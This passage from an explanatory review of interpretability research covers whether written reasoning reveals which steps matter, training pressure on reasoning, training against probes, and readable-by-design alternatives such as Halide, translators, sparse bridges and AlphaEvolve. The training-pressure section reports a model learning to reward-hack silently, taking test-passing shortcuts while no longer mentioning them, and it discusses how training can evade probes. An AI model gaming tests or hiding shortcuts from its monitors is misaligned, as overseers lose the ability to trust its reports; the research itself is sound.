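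A stricter search could remove random subsets of the other nodes, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail. A circuit that works only when a particular set of nodes is removed would then often fail. But each candidate circuit would need many tests, which would again increase the compute needed for the measurement.

### Reading which steps mattered

Written reasoning can be read without first finding a circuit, but a clear sentence in it may have had no effect on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered.

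They stopped a model's reasoning after each step and had the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that reached the original final answer shows how settled that answer was. A step's importance is

(share after the step) − (share before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the share didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look similar, but the share rose from about 52% to 94% after the second because the model had found a wrong sign.

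The researchers counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. In the answers from their smallest model, only about 1.8% of steps qualified. Finding these steps takes a lot of computation. An answer with 100 steps requires generating 5,000 continuations, and long reasoning can have more than 1,000 steps.

A language model that reads the text and rates each step would be far cheaper. The best of the four judges that Du and colleagues tried did better than chance, but its score was nine times lower than the most that anyone could achieve with such noisy measurements. Training the judges on examples helped, though mainly with wrong answers. When a trained judge picked out the 0.5% of steps it rated most important, the share that really were consequential was:

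| Final answer | Trained judges | Roughly the best possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

Even the result for wrong answers may overstate understandability, because the consequential step in those answers is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot without following the reasoning.

A necessary step can also score zero. If a capable model would always work out 7 × 8 = 56 at a certain point, writing it down doesn't change which answer the model is likely to reach, even though the answer depends on that step. The study therefore shows that readers can't reliably tell from the text where the outcome changed, at least for small models doing mathematics, but not that the text is false or useless.

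Du and colleagues also gave a model short stories about people's behaviour and asked who was in the wrong. Normally, 58% of its answers contained at least one consequential step, but only 15% did when the prompt included a hint about the answer. In most of the hinted answers without such a step, the hint seems to have settled the verdict before the model wrote its reasons, however sensible they sounded. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

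### Training pressure on written reasoning

Written reasoning becomes less reliable if training rewards or punishes its content. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on this. To estimate the effect, Google looked for signs of shortcuts in a training run that had put direct pressure on the content of the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that does nothing except pass the tests.

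Over the training run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start become 126 at the end. Those the model doesn't mention rise from about 11 to 46, while those it mentions fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged progress by the vocabulary alone would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

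Penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut might teach a model to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, mentioning a shortcut loses 1 point, and an honest attempt passes 40% of the time while a shortcut always passes. Then an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, an open shortcut earns 0 and a silent shortcut earns 1. Training will favour the silent shortcut, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

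The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. A similar run provides some evidence that the pressure on the reasoning was responsible. In that run, training had no access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

### Whether to train on interpretability tools

Many safety researchers also warn against penalizing a network during training for whatever tools detect in its internal activity. They argue that training will eventually produce the same behaviour in a form the tools miss. Some call this method "the most forbidden technique" because it also destroys the developers' means of noticing the behaviour.

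Training pressure toward understandability can also damage a model's capability. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes networks whose parts have fixed meanings from the start. The training pressure that those meanings depended on ruined the model, but adding one term to the method restored both legibility and quality.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for using interpretability in training. Its example is a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. Ordinary training improves the model's mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses sparse-autoencoder features to break the update from each example into labelled parts, such as arithmetic and pirate style. Developers could then keep the arithmetic and discard the style.

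The company sees two advantages over present methods. A comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" contains much more information than a single reward, and the labels would let developers apply it to the relevant parts of the network during training. Developers could also see unwanted lessons as the model learned them, instead of finding them in tests afterwards.

Goodfire agrees that just deleting the pirate direction from every update doesn't work. Talking like a pirate still lowers the loss, so the model learns to represent it another way. Even a filter that blocks 95% of the unwanted lesson at each step may only delay the learning. The remaining 5% still accumulates, and the model may learn to talk like a pirate after about 20 times as many steps.

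The company aims to avoid working against the loss. It cites preventative steering as one inspiration. This method adds the pirate direction to the network's activity from outside during training. The network already predicts pirate speech with this addition, so learning the style itself would reduce the loss only a little. Developers remove the added direction after training.

Goodfire takes a similar approach with probes, which are small classifiers that detect something specific in a network's activity. If training can change the activity a probe reads, it can remove the signal without changing the behaviour. Goodfire therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model while the copy read text written by the model being trained. The model being trained could then raise its reward only by writing different text. The company reports that this reduced hallucinations (false statements presented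 as fact) and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

This blocks the easiest way of fooling the probe, but the model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy classifies as true. Goodfire says its modifications have held up in its experiments so far, but this doesn't show that they would hold up in a much larger model with much more training.

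Another objection is that developers lose an independent check if they use the same tools for training and testing. Goodfire suggests keeping the two sets of tools separate. Training tools must take little compute because they run constantly, while tests before release can use slower, more thorough tools. The company admits that if all the tools share an assumption about how networks store concepts, a model could evade all of them.

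Critics on LessWrong doubt that breaking up the updates helps enough. They argue that choosing among labelled parts is safe only if the labels are correct and cover everything, because otherwise the model will learn the unwanted lesson through the parts nobody understands. Those parts can be large even in a model designed to be interpretable, such as Steerling-8B.

Unlike some others, one outside commenter is open to the idea and compares it with compassion. People feel rewarded when they merely believe a distant friend is happy, so the reward must depend on something inside the brain's model of the world, yet compassion usually lasts a lifetime. If that is right, a reward can depend on internal activity without training the activity to become misleading. The commenter also thinks many ways of doing this would be harmful, and that nobody has the theory to tell which ones.

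Goodfire's results on hallucinations are the best evidence for using probes in training, but hallucinations are a convenient case because people can check whether the probe still works by looking up whether a statement is true. If the probe were meant to detect a hidden intention, developers might have only another interpretability tool to check it against.

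## Ways to get understandability and capability together

A system can be readable in one form and capable in another. Programmers have long written readable source code and run a compiled version of it, and some researchers are trying to do the same with AI models. Others let a computer search for the best solution, but only among programs that people can read. A more ambitious idea is to build a problem's real structure into a network, which could make the network both easier to understand and better at its task.

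### Keeping one version to read and another to run

A compiler lets people have two versions of a program, source code to read and machine code to run. The machine code can be very hard to follow, because the compiler reorders steps, merges functions and removes calculations whose results the program never uses. The compiler follows rules meant to ensure that the program still gives the same results. As with matrix multiplication, these changes can make a program several times as fast while the source code stays the same.

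But compilers seldom reorganize a whole calculation, though doing so often brings the largest gains. For example, a program can blur a photograph by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. It can first average each pixel with its left and right neighbours, and then average the results with those above and below. Clear C++ code does this with two loops, one after the other. By the time the second loop starts, the program has stored horizontal averages for the whole picture, about 2 megabytes for every million pixels. It then has to fetch many of them back from slower memory.

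A faster program works through the picture in tiles 256 pixels wide and 32 high. The horizontal averages for one tile take up only about 17 kilobytes, so they can stay in the processor's fastest memory until the second step needs them. Each tile needs an extra row at the top and bottom, so the program calculates 34 rows instead of 32, about 6% more work. It also processes eight pixels at a time and divides the tiles among the processor's cores.

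Ragan-Kelley, Adams and colleagues, in *Decoupling Algorithms from Schedules for Easy Optimization of Image Processing Pipelines*, timed both versions on a quad-core processor. They also timed a version in Halide, a language for image processing that they had designed:

| Version of the blur | Milliseconds per megapixel |
| --- | --- |
| Clear C++ | 9.94 |
| Hand-tuned C++ | 0.90 |
| Halide | 0.90 |

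The hand-tuned code is 11 times as fast as the clear code, but it merges two simple steps into long, tangled code that suits only one family of processors. A Halide program keeps the two steps as two short formulas, almost the same as in the clear C++. A few separate lines, called the schedule, set the size of the tiles, how many pixels to process at once and what to run in parallel. The compiler combines the formulas and the schedule into fast code. The schedule controls only the order of the work and what the program stores or recalculates, so a bad schedule slows the program without changing its output.

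The method also works for much larger programs. A later article, *Halide*, describes a filter with 99 stages that adjusts the contrast of photographs. Adobe had spent several months developing a fast version in 262 lines of C++. A Halide version took one day to write and ran 2.3 times as fast, with 52 lines for the algorithm and 11 for the schedule. Halide code isn't always shorter, though. When Ragan-Kelley and colleagues compared it with a MATLAB program for picking out objects in images, the Halide version was about 70 times as fast but more than twice as long.

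Halide moves some of the difficulty into the schedule. Two professional Halide developers needed about an hour to write a good schedule for each unfamiliar program. Beginners struggled to write schedules at all, and even experts found them hard to maintain in larger programs. The language also rules out many ordinary programs. For example, the number of times a loop runs can't depend on values that the loop calculates.

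### Translating a model's solutions

When programmers use a compiler, they write the readable version first, and it defines what the program should do. A trained model starts out opaque, and someone has to produce a readable version afterwards. If that version disagrees with the model, the readable version is wrong, and its readers may not notice.

Kim and Lee tried this approach on written solutions to school mathematics problems, to avoid the legibility tax. They first trained a solver only to get right answers. Then they left the solver unchanged and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. The training is a variant of the prover-verifier game. A "faithful" translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. A "sneaky" translator has to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and it receives the right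 answer so that it can avoid giving it.

They also proved that if every player does as well as possible, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every translation with a right answer, and no solution with a wrong answer can fool the verifier. Real training only approximates this.

With the translator, the solver got 56.9% of problems right, compared with 57.0% on its own, a difference of one problem out of 1,024. The single model trained with the ordinary game got only 22.3%, so translation avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, but they observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

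"Faithful" here means only that the translation ends with the solver's answer, which was true in 99.8% of test cases. Suppose the solver reaches 45 in the problem about Shawna's father by a lucky guess. If the translator writes 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 5 = 45, the translation still counts as faithful. The steps prove that 45 is right, which is enough for a reader who only wants to check the answer. But they give a false picture of how the solver works, so a reader who relies on them to understand it may wrongly expect it to solve similar problems.

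Wrong answers cause more trouble because a faithful translation has to support them, and the solver was wrong 43% of the time. The reward only partly discourages the translator from making a wrong answer convincing. The translator makes four attempts at each solution, and the verifier scores them. If the solver's answer is wrong, an attempt that scores below average loses 2 points, while one that scores above average loses at most about 1.7. The translator therefore does best by making the wrong answer look slightly more convincing than it does in an average attempt. Readers still have to check the steps themselves, so the translation is useful only if it makes that easier.

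### Bridges between a dense and a sparse model

Gao and colleagues tried to make a readable counterpart of an existing dense model. Weight-sparse models take a lot of computation, so the researchers kept the dense model and trained a sparse one to match its inner workings. People could then study the sparse model while using the dense one for actual tasks.

The two models in this experiment have four layers each. Before every attention step and every layer of neurons, a "bridge" converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back again. Training has several aims:

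- The sparse model should predict Python code well.
- Each bridge should convert activity accurately in both directions.
- The models should be interchangeable partway through. For example, if the dense model does the first three steps, a bridge converts the result and the sparse model finishes, the prediction should match the dense model's own.

Either model could carry out each of the eight steps, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. The researchers trained only on mixtures that switch once from one model to the other.

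To test the bridge, researchers changed something they understood in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense one. In one test, a string opened with a double quotation mark. They edited the part of the sparse model that records the type of mark so that it recorded a single one. After they passed this edit through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

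The other test used a part of a sparse model that marks lines ending in a colon, such as those starting with "if" or "while". The researchers changed that part on a line that said "return True", which shouldn't end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

These preliminary results cover two features that the researchers picked by hand. They show that the dense model uses similar information to the sparse model at those points, but the two models could still process it differently between one bridge and the next. The dense model may also use information that the sparse model doesn't represent.

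People can check a compiler's rules one at a time, and sometimes prove them correct. Nobody has such rules for turning a dense network into a sparse one, so people have to rely on tests to judge a bridge. Passing those tests may not be enough, since many of the misleading pronoun circuits matched the full model on the sentences used to find them but failed on others. Gao and colleagues also suggest a version that would take less compute, in which the sparse model would cover only a narrow set of important texts, such as ones that involve deception. A bridge that works on those texts might still fail in a situation that nobody thought to include.

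### Searching only among readable programs

Another way to avoid an unfaithful translation is to run the readable version itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to search for better programs. A user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score programs. The language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new program, then includes some of the better ones when it asks for more changes. The language models are opaque, but the result is ordinary code that a person can read and test before using it.

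One of its results helps run Google's data centres. A program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processor cores, those cores are stranded, because no new job can use them. The system's white paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, gives the rule that it found for ranking machines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. Then

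score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the machine with the highest score is the first choice. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 40 cores, 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

On the second machine, the job would leave 36 cores with only 4 GB of memory between them, so most of those cores would probably sit idle. The terms *m*/*c* and *c*/*m* give such unbalanced choices a low score, while *c* and *m* favour emptier machines. A reader can also see that the rule would divide by zero for a job that needed no processor capacity, a flaw that would take much more work to find in a trained network.

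Google developed the rule in a simulator that used past workloads, tested it on more recent ones and then deployed it in all its data centres. On average, it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025. The rule can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

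*AlphaEvolve* reports that Google chose this rule for an important system over a network trained with deep reinforcement learning. The rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The white paper gives no score for the network, so it isn't clear how much better the rule performed.

The problem may have been unusually well suited to a rule that is both short and effective. The rule depends on only four numbers, two for the job and two for the machine, so there may be many near-best rules, some of them short. Few similar systems have had such a practical test. Of the comparable systems listed in the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), only AlphaEvolve is reported to have been used in production.

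### When readable code is still hard to understand

Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026. Its output is human-readable code, as Beyer (2026), a product manager at Google, describes it, but some of the results are much harder to understand than the scheduling rule. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, AlphaEvolve added more than 100 lines to an existing program. The new lines add random noise in several places, replace some values at random and make a limit rise and fall in cycles. A programmer can follow each line, but the code doesn't show which of these tricks are necessary or why they work.

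The system has also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean calls the design "so counterintuitive yet efficient". Engineers can check that such a circuit gives the right outputs even if they can't easily explain how it works.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems, not including AlphaEvolve, to study how programs change during this kind of search. In the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting one and contained 1.7 times as many numerical constants. The most common change was adjusting such constants, although structural changes were more likely to improve a program's score. About 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines the search had deleted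 earlier. People can read a program full of finely adjusted constants but may not be able to say why one of them is 0.37 and not 0.5.

The search can also exploit quirks of the score. Pelleriti and colleagues tested four systems' solutions to programming contest problems on hidden cases and found that two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's visible score improved while its rating on the hidden cases fell by 1,610 points. Google's test on separate workloads is therefore important, because people can't always tell from the code alone whether a rule will work on new data.

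AlphaEvolve can optimize several scores at once, so a user could add one that rewards short programs. But length is only a proxy for understandability. The approach also works only if a good readable program exists, and for tasks such as telling cats from dogs there may not be one.

### Building in the structure of the problem

A restriction that matches how the problem works mostly rules out bad solutions, and people know in advance what the restricted part of the system does. As a small example, Gao and colleagues found that giving the weight-sparse models a table of which tokens tend to follow which lowered the loss. The table helps because some tokens do tend to follow others, which people knew before training began.

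People rarely know a problem's structure so well. The researcher John Wentworth argues that guessing the structure is a mistake. He compares it to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city or any existing map. If the map is completely wrong, adjusting it without looking won't help.

In one of Wentworth's examples, someone proposes making networks readable by shaping them like decision trees. Researchers have already tried combining many trees into random forests, which were messy inside and performed poorly by today's standards. Someone else proposes sparsity. Wentworth agrees that the world is sparse in some sense, but says this leaves too many details open, such as which part of the network should be sparse and how training should encourage it. If some of these details are wrong, the network looks like a mess, and researchers can't tell from looking at it which ones to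 change.

This last step can greatly affect how many designs a researcher has to try. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices. If only one combination works and all the others look equally bad, the researcher will have to try about half of the 1,048,576 combinations on average. If each right choice makes the network a little clearer on its own, about 20 comparisons are enough.

Leo Gao, the first author of the work on weight-sparse models, replied that crude guesses have already brought progress. Sparse autoencoders are based on the guess that only a few concepts are active at a time. Gao thinks the features they find are closer to the real concepts than neurons are, though the method could have found only meaningless patterns. Weight-sparse training adds the guess that each concept interacts directly with only a few others. With this addition, behaviours that used to require a huge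 tangle of features became simple circuits. Gao plans to keep adding such constraints and to check each time whether the model becomes easier to understand.

Sparse autoencoders are now a weaker example, because Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from their features were no smaller than circuits made from neurons. The evidence from weight-sparse models is stronger. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of equally capable dense models. Gao and colleagues also found that limiting how many neurons could be active helped up to a point, but that a tighter limit made the frontier worse again. A researcher can use such results to decide both whether a guess is right and how far to apply it. Wentworth could still object that the number of connections is only a proxy, so a smaller circuit isn't necessarily closer to the real structure.

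### If the guess is right

A commenter on Wentworth's argument pointed out that a restriction such as sparsity forces a trade-off between understandability and capability only if it interferes with finding the structure that training is meant to find. In that case, a weak restriction leaves the network almost as messy as before, and a strong one cripples it, as the large amount of computing that sparse models need suggests. A restriction that matched the structure would make it easier to find, so making the network more understandable would also help make it more capable.

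Developers would then adopt the method eagerly. The commenter saw this as partly a danger, because models might become more capable before anyone understood them well enough to make them safe. Gao doubts that the gains would be large, and thinks that even a complete understanding of a GPT model wouldn't make training much cheaper and that the same effort spent on ordinary research would achieve far more.

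A synthetic biologist who joined the discussion had built a correct guess about DNA's structure into a small language model for bacterial DNA. DNA has two strands, in which A always pairs with T and C with G, and cells read the strands in opposite directions, so AACG on one strand is CGTT on the other. The biologist designed the model to reflect this symmetry, so that switching strands changed its activity in a predictable way. Models with the symmetry trained far more quickly than models without it.

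The built-in symmetry didn't make the features clearer. Ordinary models had learned many features that responded the same way to both strands, but the symmetric models never seemed to learn any. Each of two well-known 22-letter patterns had a group of neurons, with each neuron responding to one position in the pattern, rather than the single neuron the biologist had hoped to find. The most useful tool was a chart of how similar the model's activations were to one another, which requires very few assumptions about what the features look like.

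The biologist thought this supported Wentworth's view, but part of the story fits Gao's better. After months of trial and error, the biologist had found an activation function that gave the model many neurons with recognizable meanings, and it still trained without trouble. The account is informal and has no figures, so it can't settle the argument, but it suggests that true structure can speed up learning without making a network easier to read.

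### Building in human perception

Developers can also give a model structure based on human judgments. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, a study from the 2026 ICLR conference, compared three image networks: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; a version of DINOv2 trained further to match people's judgments of which images are similar; and DINOv3, a newer network in the same family. The version trained to match human judgments was significantly more interpretable than the other two.

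This fits Flint's idea that understandability depends on the concepts a reader already has. The features of the matched version tended to cover a smaller area of the image, but they were also less visually rich, so the network may have lost some detail. Still, earlier studies had found that such training helps with several visual tasks, so it may be possible to improve both understandability and capability.

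*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six image networks in a study with 377 people. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas marked, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, an ordinary network trained on labelled images scored 86. Four newer networks of similar size, trained for more general use, scored between 71 and 80.

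Greater capability doesn't seem to explain why the newer networks were harder to understand. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark they examined. But with only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

Two other properties were associated with higher interpretability: having features that are active in a small area of the picture, and grouping images into the same broad categories as people do. Matching people's finer judgments of similarity made no difference. Participants' confidence was a poor guide, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which had the lowest score for locating features.

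Small, local features are the more promising of the two to build in, because an object in a photograph usually occupies one area. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages such features, scored 79.6, compared with 71 for DINOv2. The two networks also differ in other ways, so local features may not explain the whole improvement.
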